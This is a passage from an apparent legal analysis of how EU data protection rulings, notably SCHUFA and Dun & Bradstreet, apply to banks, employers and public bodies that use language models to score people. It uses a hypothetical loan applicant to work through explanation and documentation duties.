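The unit could write the criteria into the prompt. An instruction to flag everyone who booked late, paid in cash and is flying a certain route is a written rule fixed in advance. But a prompt does not confine the model to the listed criteria, and ordinary code would apply such a simple rule more reliably. A vaguer instruction, such as to flag suspicious travel plans, leaves the model to supply the criteria. A reasoning model might write out its criteria for a particular passenger only after processing her record, so they would not have been fixed in advance.

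Language models are attractive mainly because they can process free text, but the court's rulings on passenger data allow little of it. In Opinion 1/15, the court objected to a field for "general remarks" in passenger records because nothing limited what the field could contain. In 2022 the court restricted the equivalent field in the PNR Directive to a list of details about unaccompanied children. These limits don't apply to a bank that feeds a customer's entire correspondence into a model, but the bank would be processing the kind of unrestricted text that the court prevented the police from using.

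A unit would be in a stronger legal position if it used the model only to suggest criteria. The model could search past cases for patterns, officers could reject those that make no sense or serve as proxies for ethnicity, and ordinary code could apply the rest. This should satisfy paragraph 194 on either reading, because people would decide on every rule before the software applied it. The officers would have to examine the suggestions properly, because approving a list of 500 correlations in an afternoon would not be a real review.

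### Banks, employers and welfare offices

The court was interpreting a security directive in light of the Charter, so the ruling does not directly bind a bank or an employer. The term "pre-determined criteria" comes from that directive and does not appear in the GDPR, which does not apply when police authorities process data to fight crime. Ana, the loan applicant, could use the ruling against her bank only by analogy.

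Paragraph 194 would not help Ana much, because it depends on the directive's wording. Paragraph 195 would be more useful to her. The GDPR entitles her to contest an automated decision, and she cannot do this effectively if nobody knows why the model gave her a score of 54. The bank could reply that it assesses only people who ask for a loan, whereas the police screen everyone who flies, and that being refused a loan is less serious than being suspected of terrorism. These differences might justify giving Ana a less detailed explanation, but they would not justify giving her none.

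The Constitutional Council's 2018 decision is more directly relevant to French public bodies because it concerned ordinary administrative decisions, not security. A welfare office that let a language model with frozen weights decide alone could argue that the model does not revise its own rules. But the office would still have to explain to each applicant in detail how the model handled her case, and a supplier's general description of the model would not be enough.

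## 2023: SCHUFA and when a score counts as the decision

Unlike the passenger data ruling, Article 22 GDPR applies directly to Ana's loan application. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted that article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023), better known as SCHUFA, after the credit agency. It held that an agency's score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract. On this reasoning, a company that sells scores from a language model may be making decisions about people it has never dealt with.

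### OQ's score

A lender refused a loan to a consumer, whom the court calls OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA calculates a score by assigning each person to a group with comparable characteristics and assuming that the person will behave as the others in the group did.

OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA described its method in broad terms and told her what her score was, which legal scholar Nathan Genicot's *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) gives as 85.96 percent. SCHUFA refused to disclose which facts went into the score and how much each counted, because it regarded this as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

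In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She challenged the rejection in the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

### The three conditions

In paragraphs 43 to 50, the court split Article 22(1) into three conditions (a decision, solely automated processing, and legal or similarly significant effects) and found that the score itself met all of them.

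The GDPR does not define "decision". The court read the word broadly, partly because recital 71 states that a decision "may include a measure", and concluded that it covers the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.

The Court of Justice dealt with the word "solely" in one paragraph. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's work was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court had already described the score as automated in its question. The Court of Justice looked at how SCHUFA produced the score, not at how the bank reached its refusal. A loan officer's signature on the refusal letter therefore does not by itself take the score out of Article 22.

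On the third condition, the Court of Justice relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the applicant's score is insufficient. A score with that much influence affects the applicant significantly. The Court of Justice concluded that such a score plays a "determining role" and is itself a decision.

Genicot finds it curious that the court asked whether the score determines the outcome for the customer when it examined the score's effects, rather than when it examined whether the score was a "decision". This matters for language models because most assessments that a model returns about a person could easily meet the first two conditions, so disputes will probably be about how much the output influences whoever receives it.

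### Closing a gap

If SCHUFA had been right that it only prepared the bank's decision, OQ would have had difficulty getting an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one under Article 15(1)(h), because it would not have made an automated decision. The bank might have owed her one, but it generally would not know how the agency calculated the score. The court concluded in paragraphs 61 to 63 that this would leave a gap in legal protection and a way around Article 22.

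The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it (paragraph 52). The article's wording, a "right not to be subject" to automated decisions, could also mean that people have to object first. Under the court's reading, a bank that automates its refusals without a valid exception breaks the law even if no applicant complains.

Paragraphs 64 to 70 set out the consequences. An agency may produce such a score only if an exception in Article 22(2) applies and the agency meets the requirements on safeguards and sensitive data. A national law that authorises such scores must itself contain safeguards, including a duty to minimise errors and the right to have a person intervene. The agency also needs a legal basis under Article 6, as for any use of personal data. National law may not fix in advance how to balance the agency's interests against the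 individual's.

### A question of fact

The CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's account of how banks use SCHUFA's scores, and another court may hear different evidence about another bank, a landlord or an employer. Genicot points out that the same score can count as a decision when one bank uses it as the only criterion, but not when another bank weighs it with other information. An agency has to inform people before it processes their data, and at that point it may not know how its customers will use the score.

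Genicot suggests treating every agency score as a decision. He cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose a consumer's score and the main factors that lowered it, whatever anyone later does with the score. His rule would be easier to apply, but it goes further than the CJEU's ruling, which covers only scores that someone draws on strongly.

In January 2026, the Higher Regional Court (OLG) of Bamberg gave notice in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) that it intended to dismiss an appeal against a credit agency. The claimant had only a vague suspicion about why a rental contract had fallen through. The court required concrete evidence that the score had led to a harmful decision without a third party intervening on its own responsibility. It observed that a landlord may prefer a tenant who offers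 more rent. The agency did not have to help prove anything, because it cannot see what landlords do. The court cited similar orders from Munich and Hamm.

The point about landlords is reasonable, since the CJEU had ruled on evidence about banks. But the requirement that nobody else step in is stricter than the CJEU's test, because an employee can take responsibility for a refusal and still draw strongly on the score. Bamberg's rule on proof is also hard on applicants, who cannot see how the bank or landlord decided either.

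The Bayreuth Regional Court had taken the opposite approach in April 2025, presuming that a company that pays for scores is decisively influenced by them unless someone proves otherwise (LG Bayreuth, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall*, 2025). Payment alone is rather weak evidence, because a company might buy a score and give it little weight. In *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, Janal (2026) criticised the German civil courts for mostly carrying on as before and failing to make EU law effective. Three weeks later, the German Federal Court of Justice eased the burden on applicants by having courts presume that a score caused a refusal if the refusal came soon after the agency sent the score (Hubrig, *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, 2026).

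### KSV1870 and the one-minute rejection

A consumer applied online to the energy supplier Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The supplier had relied on a score from the credit agency KSV1870, and the Austrian data protection authority found that no human had taken part in the rejection, as datenschutz-notizen reports. In September 2025, after complaints initiated by the privacy organisation noyb, the authority prohibited KSV1870 from calculating and transmitting scores about this consumer for use in automated decisions, unless the consumer consents.

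The authority treated the supplier more leniently, accepting that its automated check was necessary for entering into a contract but reprimanding it for telling the consumer too little. KSV1870 could not rely on the same exception because it had no contract with the consumer.

Austria's highest administrative court also follows the CJEU's approach. In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) restated that profiling is itself an automated decision if it decisively guides what a third party does and thereby significantly affects the person.

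### Losing a way to pay

A refused loan is clearly serious, but courts disagree about smaller disadvantages. In August 2025 Austria's Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof) asked the CJEU about the mail-order company Universal Versand, in case C-568/25. The court's request, *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2025, Dutch version), describes how the company decides which customers may pay by invoice or in instalments.

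When a new customer chooses one of these methods, software queries a credit agency. If the agency does not know the customer, the company refuses the method. Otherwise the customer gets a red, yellow or green rating. Red means refusal, green means acceptance, and an employee examines the yellow cases. A customer the software turns down can still order and pay by credit card or PayPal.

An Austrian consumer association sued, and two lower courts sided with the company. The Supreme Court also leans towards finding the effect insignificant as long as reasonable ways to pay remain, but it is unsure because of the CJEU's SCHUFA ruling. The association compares losing the option to pay in instalments to losing access to credit.

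That comparison is stronger for instalments than for invoices. The average order is worth 650 euros, and being offered PayPal does little for a customer who cannot pay that much at once. A customer who merely prefers an invoice loses much less. The case still appears to be pending in December 2026. Its outcome will also matter for companies that let a language model decide on deposits, payment plans or other terms without refusing a customer outright.

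### When a language model's output is the decision

If ordinary code turns Ana's score of 54 into a refusal, the bank has made an automated decision. A vendor that supplied the score has made one too. The vendor would still have made an automated decision if a loan officer had the final say but refused almost everyone with a low score.

The CJEU's broad reading of "decision" did not depend on the form of the result, and an agency could hardly escape Article 22 by replacing a percentage with the word "refuse". The vendor might object that the court ruled on a "probability value" and that 54 is only a number that a language model wrote, but this objection is weak for the same reason.

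The judgment does not settle what happens if the bank runs the model itself and an officer signs the refusals. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection when one company produces the score and another makes the final decision, and here the bank does both. The bank could argue that the only decision is the officer's. But if that were right, it could avoid Article 22 by moving the scoring in-house, which would fit badly with the court's aim of preventing circumvention.

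A ranking can be a decision for some people and not for others. If an employer reads only the top twenty of 300 applications, the ranking alone determines that the other 280 are rejected. If the employer then weighs the top twenty carefully, the ranking does not determine which of them gets the job.

Summaries are harder to classify because they don't always evaluate the person. A half-page that lists Ana's income, debts and payments in a fixed order may not evaluate her at all. One that begins "unreliable payer, two recent defaults" does evaluate her, and a hurried officer may refuse the loan because of that line. A summary plays a determining role if officers rarely open the full file and would often have decided differently if they had read it.

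An agent's steps before the refusal can also matter. If the agent closes Ana's application because it wrongly finds a payslip missing, she loses the loan even though the agent never assessed her creditworthiness.

The same test applies to public bodies. The Hague court left open whether a hit from the SyRI software counted as a decision, and the answer would depend largely on what officials did with the hits. If a city investigates nearly everyone whom a language model flags, the flag is probably the decision, but this is harder to argue if employees examine the files and discard half the flags.

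### Records that would show it

The obvious figure to collect is the override rate, the share of cases in which employees depart from the model's result. It can mislead. Suppose a bank's officers decide on 1,000 applications after seeing the model's score:

| Score | Applications | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| 60 or above | 950 | 95 | 10% |
| Total | 1,000 | 144 | 14% |

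The officers overrode the model 96 times, approving one applicant with a low score and refusing 95 with high scores. A low score therefore led to refusal in 49 out of 50 cases, which is very close to the pattern in the SCHUFA case. The bank has to record outcomes by score, because the overall override rate of nearly 10 percent can suggest independent judgement. The CJEU did not say how far below "almost all" the share of low scores that lead to refusal can fall before a score stops playing a determining role.

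Even 98 percent does not prove that the score caused the refusals, because the officers might have refused the same people anyway. The bank could test this by having officers decide on a random sample of files before they see the score. If they would have refused 47 of the 50 without it, the score made little difference, but if they would have refused only 25, it made a large one.

The bank can also run a more direct test, because a language model can give the same file different scores. The bank could show one officer a closed file with the lower score and another officer the same file with the higher one. If decisions usually change with the score, the officers are drawing strongly on it.

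For a ranking, the employer would need to record which applications someone opened and how often it interviewed candidates ranked below the cut-off. For summaries, the bank should log whether officers opened the underlying documents. Timestamps also help, as the one-minute rejection in the KSV1870 case shows. Without such records, an organisation will find it hard to show that its employees do more than confirm the model's results, though what makes a review genuine is a separate question.

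The CJEU noted in paragraph 67 that a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the GDPR's principles. A vendor must therefore get figures from its customers, because it cannot tell from its own records whether its scores count as decisions.

### The bank, the vendor and the model developer

Suppose Ana's bank buys its scores from a screening vendor that sends her file to the company that developed the language model. The vendor chooses the data, writes the prompt and sets the scale. If the bank nearly always follows the score, the vendor is in much the same position as KSV1870. The bank and the vendor then both make automated decisions, and each must inform Ana and have its own exception.

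If the vendor only runs the bank's prompt on the bank's data, following the bank's instructions, it is what the GDPR calls a processor. In that case the bank determines why and how the model assesses Ana, so the bank has to answer for the score, including any parts of the process it does not understand.

The judgment does not deal with model developers. The developer of a general-purpose model has shaped how the model responds to Ana's file, but did not decide that anyone should assess her as a borrower. It is therefore hard to treat the developer as the controller for the processing behind her refusal. The developer would bear more responsibility if it sold a ready-made credit check with its own criteria. If it kept her file to train future models, it could also become the controller for that separate use.

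This division of duties does not fully close the gap that worried the court. SCHUFA knew its formula and chose to keep it secret, so a duty to explain could make it disclose something. With a language model, the vendor knows the prompt, the bank knows the outcome and the developer has the weights, but perhaps none of them knows why Ana got 54. At the least, their contracts should require them to keep the prompts and outputs and, as in passenger screening, to use a fixed model version.

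According to datenschutz-notizen, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros in September 2025 after it gave boilerplate answers to questions about automated credit card rejections. A bank that forwards its vendor's brochure to Ana would take a similar risk.

### Contract

The exception for decisions necessary for a contract applied to the supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, but not to the agency, KSV1870. The supplier could therefore automate its check, but the agency could not provide the score for it without the consumer's consent. A vendor that sells language model scores would face the same problem.

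How strictly to read "necessary" remains an open question. In *Universal Versand*, the Oberster Gerichtshof asked whether the automation itself must be necessary or only the decision. It favours the first, stricter reading, under which it matters whether people could do the work with reasonable effort. The appeal court had found that they could not in practice, because the company receives 50,000 to 60,000 orders a month and customers expect an immediate answer. The consumer association replied that the company should hire enough staff.

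About 90 percent of the orders involve invoices or instalments, so a month with 60,000 orders would require about 54,000 checks. At five minutes each, they would take 4,500 hours, or the work of about 28 full-time employees. This would be expensive but possible, though customers who order at midnight would have to wait. An employer with 300 applications has a much weaker case, since spending five minutes on each would take 25 hours.

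The Austrian court also asked whether the data must be objectively suitable for predicting default and who has to prove that it is. Universal Versand's privacy notice mentions address, age and type of product, and claims that customers who pay for their email service default less often. The court questioned why the company needs to turn down customers just because the agency does not know them.

If the CJEU requires suitable data, a bank could probably justify using Ana's late payments but would struggle to justify using the tone of her letter. If the bank used a language model, it could not easily show that the tone made no difference. The safest course would be to remove such material before giving the file to the model.

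### Law

A welfare office usually has no contract with applicants, so it will mostly need a law that authorises automated decisions and provides safeguards. Private companies can also rely on such laws. In the SCHUFA case, the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that section 31 of the German Federal Data Protection Act was compatible with EU law. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but pointed out that if the section was incompatible, SCHUFA would necessarily be in breach of Article 22.

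Germany replaced section 31 with a new section 37a on 20 November 2026. Six days later, the country's data protection authorities explained its scope in *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (Datenschutzkonferenz, 2026). In their view, the section creates an exception to the prohibition in Article 22, but a company still needs a separate legal basis under Article 6 to process personal data. They add that a company relying on its legitimate interests should take account of the considerations behind the section's lists of criteria, even if a person makes the final decision.

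The new section applies to probability values, so a bank that wanted to use it for a language model might have to show that Ana's 54 expresses a probability. A bank can check a traditional score against how often people with that score repaid their loans. A number that a model writes after reading a letter can't be read as a probability until someone has tested it in the same way.

### Explicit consent

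The Austrian authority left consent as KSV1870's only route for the consumer in that case. On 26 November 2026, the German authorities addressed consent given through standard terms in Datenschutzkonferenz's *Keine Bonitätsprüfung vor Auswahl der Zahlart (antizipierte Zahlartensteuerung)* (2026), which concerns shops that check customers' credit before showing them the ways to pay. Such consent will usually be invalid there, because customers do not give it clearly, freely and with enough information. A shop that asks for consent separately must tell customers how they can buy through the same channel without consenting.

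The authorities were discussing consent to a credit check, but Article 22 requires explicit consent, so its standard can hardly be lower. If Ana's bank wants to rely on her consent, it should use the same website to offer her an assessment by a person, and tell her about it before she chooses. An employer would find it harder to rely on consent, because a candidate may fear that asking for a human reader will count against her.

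## 2025–2026: Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an explanation

When a score counts as an automated decision, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the person scored to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The 2023 SCHUFA ruling did not settle how much information that is. The Court of Justice addressed this in February 2025, in a case about a phone contract that cost ten euros a month. It held that people can demand an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice specified what SCHUFA has to explain about its scores.

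### A good score and a refusal

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned a customer identified as CK. A mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with her because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had rated her, in an automated assessment, as not creditworthy enough for payments of ten euros a month. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic involved.

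D&B went to court and argued that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell CK more than it already had. It had sent her a score and told her that it had weighted certain sociodemographic data about her equally. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court decided that this was not enough for CK to understand how D&B had arrived at its prediction. The decision became final, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused. The city considered D&B's duty fulfilled, even though D&B had told CK nothing more since the decision.

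CK then went to the Administrative Court in Vienna. The court noticed that the score D&B had disclosed to her suggested very good credit standing, yet she was a bad risk even for ten euros a month according to the assessment behind the refusal. The court saw clear signs that D&B's information was wrong.

The same data can produce both results, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agency rates CK's age at 90 points out of 100, her sex at 80 and her address at 10. With equal weights, her score is 60. If the address counts for 80 percent and the other two for 10 percent each, her score is 25. With a threshold of 50, she passes only under equal weighting. The judgment does not establish what caused the difference in the real case. But even if the factors were weighted equally, being told this would not help CK much, because without the three ratings she could not see that her address had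 lowered her score.

### Where the court found the right

The Vienna court asked how much D&B had to disclose and whether CK had to be able to check it. The Court of Justice began by comparing translations of Article 15(1)(h). The information must be useful in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, relevant in the Romanian, and important in the Spanish and Polish. The English word "meaningful" can mean either easy to understand or valuable. The Court of Justice treated these meanings as complementary, so information that is relevant but incomprehensible does not satisfy the article.

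The court read "logic" just as broadly. The Czech version of the article uses a word for procedure and the Polish version a word for principles. The court combined the two and concluded that the article covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which a controller automatically uses personal data to obtain a specific result.

The purpose of Article 15(1)(h) mattered even more. Article 22(3) lets people express their point of view about an automated decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Drawing also on recital 71, the court found in paragraph 57 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and the result in their own case. A brochure about how language models work might explain part of the mechanism, but not why Ana, the loan applicant, got a score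 of 54.

Given this purpose, the bank can also test its explanation by asking whether Ana could write a sensible objection after reading it. If the bank writes only that her "payment behaviour" lowered the score, she does not know what to dispute, but if it names the two late payments and their dates, she may be able to show that a bank error caused one of them.

### Neither the formula nor every step

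Under paragraph 59 of the judgment, a controller may not simply hand over a complex mathematical formula or describe every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. If the bank gave Ana the language model's weights and the code that runs it, she would have nearly the whole calculation and still not know why she was turned down.

Under paragraph 61, the explanation must let people understand which of their data the controller used, however complex the system is. The bank therefore cannot reply that neural networks are too complicated to explain. If it decides automatically with a system nobody can explain, it breaches Article 15(1)(h) every time a rejected applicant asks for an explanation, even if the system is accurate. The court did not say that such a system is unlawful in itself.

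Paragraph 62 offers an easier way to comply. The Court of Justice said that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Ana's bank might give this kind of counterfactual explanation by writing that she would have scored 58 with one late payment instead of two, and 63 with none. The explanation is short, reveals no formula, and points to facts she can dispute. The bank can get the figures by changing her file and rerunning the model, although getting reliable figures this way is difficult.

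It is less clear whether a counterfactual alone is enough. "Transparent and intelligible" describes the form of the explanation, but paragraph 58 also requires it to cover the procedure and principles actually applied. A true counterfactual can also mislead, for example if the bank tells Ana about the late payments but omits that a different street name would also have brought her to 60. The court referred to changes in "the personal data taken into account", which suggests that the bank must cover everything that made a real difference. With a language model, that could include the tone of Ana's letter.

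### The profile behind the refusal

In paragraphs 64 and 65, the Court of Justice dealt with the contradiction in CK's case. If D&B had given the phone operator a profile without showing it to CK, she could demand access to it, because data that a controller generates about a person are personal data. If that profile differed from the result D&B had disclosed to her, D&B also had to explain the difference. It could not satisfy her request by explaining a calculation that played no part in the refusal.

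A bank could easily make this mistake with a language model. When Ana asks for an explanation, an employee might run her file again and ask the model to justify the result. This time the model might return 58, with reasons that fit a 58. The bank turned her down because of the 54, so it has to disclose and explain that score. If the bank originally ran the file five times and used the lowest score, that was also part of the procedure it actually applied, and Ana would have good reason to object to it.

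### What the Vienna expert wanted

The Vienna court had appointed an expert, who drew up a list of the minimum that D&B should disclose. The Court of Justice did not go through the list item by item, but its reasoning allows a comparison:

| The expert's list | What follows from the judgment |
|---|---|
| CK's personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex | CK must learn which data D&B used and can demand access to them |
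| The mathematical formula | Not sufficient by itself, and D&B does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm |
| The value D&B gave CK for each factor | Not mentioned, but saying how different data would have changed the result can suffice |
| The intervals within which different data receive the same value | Not mentioned, though counterfactuals would reveal some of the limits |
| A list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's score | If the list contains other people's data, an authority or court decides what CK may see |

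The expert wanted CK to be able to verify the explanation. With the formula and her own values, she could have redone the calculation, and other people's scores would have shown whether D&B applied the same rule to everyone. With only counterfactuals, she has to take the agency's word. The judgment requires the explanation to be true, but it does not give CK everything she would need to check it herself. She had reason to doubt D&B only because her good score plainly contradicted the refusal, and someone with a mediocre score might never notice that their explanation was false.

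With a language model, even full disclosure would not provide everything on the expert's list. The model assigns no separate value to Ana's job or her payment record and has no intervals to look up. The closest equivalent to redoing the sum would be running the same file through the same version of the model with the same prompt and settings.

### Who decides what is a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to information about themselves if access would endanger a trade secret of the controller or a third party. The Court of Justice held that EU law does not allow such a general rule, because access must be decided case by case. A controller that says part of the explanation is secret or contains other people's data must give that part to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

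A court can order full or partial disclosure, but no more than the person needs to enforce her rights effectively. For example, an agency with a table of points might have to show a rejected applicant only the rows that apply to her. The court's weighing of interests may not leave the person with no information at all.

The judgment also quotes the EU directive on trade secrets, which lets judges protect confidential material by restricting documents and hearings to a small group and publishing their rulings without the secret passages. The group must include at least one person from each side, as well as the lawyers. These rules apply to lawsuits over the unlawful use of trade secrets, and the Court of Justice did not say that cases like CK's have to follow them. They would still be a sensible model for a dispute about a bank's prompt, which competitors could copy in seconds.

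### When the model belongs to an outside developer

D&B had its own method and could have submitted it. Ana's bank may have access to its language model only over the internet, but as the controller it still owes her the explanation. It could give a court the complete prompt with Ana's file, the model's output and any reasoning text it received, the settings, and the code that compares the score with the threshold. It could also submit its test results and the developer's documentation. The bank may regard the prompt and the threshold as trade secrets, and the procedure in the judgment is well suited to such secrets.

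The bank cannot submit model weights it does not have. The Court of Justice did not consider this situation, although its rejection of the Austrian rule also covers third parties' secrets. A developer's secrets must therefore be weighed against Ana's right to an explanation, and do not automatically override it. Under Article 58(1)(e) of the GDPR, a data protection authority can demand all the information it needs from a processor as well as a controller, so it can demand information directly from a developer that handles Ana's file only on the bank's behalf. A court may find it harder to obtain evidence from a developer outside the EU.

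Even if the developer handed over the weights, the judges could not tell from them why Ana got 54, and the trade secret procedure cannot help if nobody has an explanation to disclose. An expert could help the judges more by running the same model under supervision, changing one fact at a time and recording the scores. The developer would not have to reveal the weights. The bank would need to secure this access in its contract, and the developer would have to keep the old version available for as long as rejected applicants can sue. Otherwise the expert would be testing a different model from the one that scored Ana.

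### SCHUFA wins four appeals

German courts used to protect scoring methods more strongly. In 2014, under the data protection law of the time, the Federal Court of Justice treated SCHUFA's formula, the weights of its elements and how it formed comparison groups as trade secrets, according to conference slides by Blasek (2025). On 21 October 2026 the same court decided four new cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25).

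SCHUFA sent each claimant a letter in 2023 (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). Each letter listed the scores SCHUFA had sent to companies in the previous twelve months, the probability that the person would meet their obligations, and a risk rating for each type of data. These types included past payment defaults, credit activity in the previous year, the amount of credit in use and the length of the person's credit history. SCHUFA also gave each claimant a "base score", which it calculates only for the person concerned.

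One claimant had a base score of 20.22 percent. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that the probabilities SCHUFA had sent to a single bank about him ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent. The letter did not explain why the highest was more than ten times the lowest. He already had a great deal of information about himself, but he could not tell from it which facts had caused the changes.

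In October 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose more, including how it weighted the data. SCHUFA appealed to the Federal Court of Justice and won all four cases, so the Dresden court has to hear them again, as ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported on the day of the ruling. But according to Rijo, the Federal Court's written reasons rejected SCHUFA's general claim that explaining its weighting would reveal a protected algorithm. If a score really decided whether a bank or shop would deal with someone, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighted those ratings against one another. The Dresden court now has to examine each score separately, and the claimants have to reword two requests that were too vague.

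This requirement appears to go further than the counterfactual that the Court of Justice accepted in paragraph 62. In the invented calculation for CK, the agency would have to say that it rated her address very poorly and gave it much more weight than her age. The court in Dresden may have to decide at the new hearing whether a phrase such as "much more weight" is enough or SCHUFA has to provide figures.

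SCHUFA's method rates types of data, so SCHUFA can look up those ratings and explain them. A bank that uses a language model has no such ratings. It could test how much the application form, the payment record and the correspondence each affected Ana's score, but the results would be estimates of the model's behaviour and could differ from one applicant's file to the next. If German courts apply the October rulings to language models, they will have to decide whether such estimates are good enough.

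### Only after a refusal

The October rulings help people prove that a score led to a refusal, but people who have not suffered a concrete disadvantage cannot demand the detailed explanation. Pfitzer writes that the court made proof considerably easier, whereas Schebitz (2026), in *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, sees more clarity but also higher hurdles. Both are accurate, depending on whether a company has already turned the person down.

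Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, also requires an actual decision. A mail-order company looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and in 2021 he asked the credit agency for information. The data protection authority and a lower court sided with him, the court because such scores could lead the company to refuse purchases by invoice or in instalments. In June 2026, more than five years after his first request, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof set the lower court's judgment aside because nobody had established that the company had taken a specific decision about him, and the possibility of one was not enough.

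In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Beata Hubrig criticises the German court for turning a right that should let people control how others use their data into a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The wording of Article 15(1)(h) mostly supports the courts. It leaves some room for a broader duty, but the Court of Justice has explained what controllers must provide only for cases involving an automated decision. Hubrig's criticism is strongest for people who want to find an error before they apply for a mortgage. They can demand their stored data and existing scores without waiting for a refusal, but the description companies must give them unasked under Articles 13 and 14 will usually be too general to reveal the error.

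According to Rijo, the German court also doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the base score. The doubt is understandable, because no company uses this score to decide about anyone. But someone with a good base score and a bad score at the bank is in a similar position to CK, who received one result while the phone operator relied on another. Paragraph 65 of the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment would give that person a strong argument for having the difference explained.

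Under this condition, the right to an explanation of a decision made with a language model depends on what happened to the person. If an employer rejects 280 of 300 applicants because of the model's ranking, all 280 can ask for an explanation. An applicant who reached the interview probably has no right to an explanation of why she ranked only nineteenth.

### A simpler score and a fine

SCHUFA replaced the disputed scoring method while the four cases were in court. It introduced an online account for private individuals in December 2025 and launched its new score in 2026, according to BIIA's *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025*. The previous method gave one person several scores. In an example from Blasek, someone with a base score of 99.62 percent scored 9955 for banks, 9947 for cooperative banks and 9988 for online shops. The new score is a simple sum of points, so SCHUFA can show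 people how many they received and what would have earned them more.

That should meet most of the Federal Court of Justice's demands, but it has not ended the criticism. In questions that the German federal government answered in May (Bundesregierung, 2026), members of parliament objected that people still depend on assessments they can hardly follow. A table of points shows that a recently settled default earns 100 points, but not why it earns 100 rather than 150. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment entitles people to learn which rules a company applied to them, but it does not oblige the company to prove in the same answer that those rules are sensible.

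A lender that replaces a scorecard with a language model moves in the opposite direction from SCHUFA, using more data and no fixed points. If it answers rejected customers with boilerplate, it risks a fine like the one in Hamburg, which came seven months after the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment. A language model could write each rejected customer a different, personal-sounding letter at almost no cost, but the letter would be just as inadequate as boilerplate if its reasons had nothing to do with the rejection.

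### What the bank must tell Ana

Taken together, the rulings require the bank's answer to Ana to contain at least the following:

- **The result.** Her score was 54, the bank required 60, and software refused the loan for that reason without an employee looking at her file.
- **Her data.** The bank has to say what information about her went into the prompt, including her letters and anything it obtained from a credit agency. She can also ask for a copy, to check for mistakes.
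- **The procedure.** A language model read this information and produced the score. If the bank ran the model several times or adjusted the result, it has to say so.
- **The reasons.** The bank has to explain how much her late payments, her eight months in the job and any other influential information affected the score, and what would have had to be different for her to reach 60.
- **Other scores.** If the bank or its vendor has given her a different score, it has to explain the difference.
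- **Anything it withholds.** The bank should say what kind of information it considers secret and why. It must be ready to submit this information to the data protection authority or a court.

The answer has to be short and in plain language. The bank should also tell Ana how to contest the refusal and reach an employee who can change it, since the explanation is meant to help her contest it. The exact model version, full prompt and test results would only clutter the letter, but the bank needs to keep them in case she sues.

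The item on reasons is the hardest, because the explanation has to be both intelligible and true to the procedure "actually applied". With a scorecard, the bank can copy the reasons straight from the calculation. For example, it could tell Ana that two late payments lowered her score by ten points, which is easy to understand and exactly what happened. A language model calculates its score using billions of weights. A complete account of that calculation would be accurate but useless to Ana, and paragraph 59 rules it out.

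The bank could send her the reasons the model itself writes, which are easy to read, but experiments would have to show whether they are the real ones. Counterfactuals have a firmer basis because the bank can test them, though they show how the score responds to changes in the file and not how the model calculates it. The Court of Justice asked for a concise explanation, so it must have accepted that controllers would simplify, but it did not accept an explanation of a different calculation, which is what CK seems to have received. Courts have yet to decide how far a simplified account of a language model can depart from the real calculation before it counts as an explanation of a different one.

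## 2024–2026: The AI Act and the attempt to rewrite Article 22

The EU's 2024 AI Act gives people a right to an explanation in addition to the one in the GDPR. This new right applies even if a human makes the final decision. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone much of the Act and, in a separate bill, to make automated decisions easier to justify under Article 22 GDPR. The postponement became law in July 2026, but the bill on Article 22 had not passed by December 2026, so people still depend mainly on the GDPR as the courts have interpreted it.

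### High-risk systems

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing creditworthiness, filtering job applications and evaluating who is eligible for essential public benefits. It is less clear whether the list covers a model like SyRI, which only picks people to investigate and does not grant or withdraw benefits.

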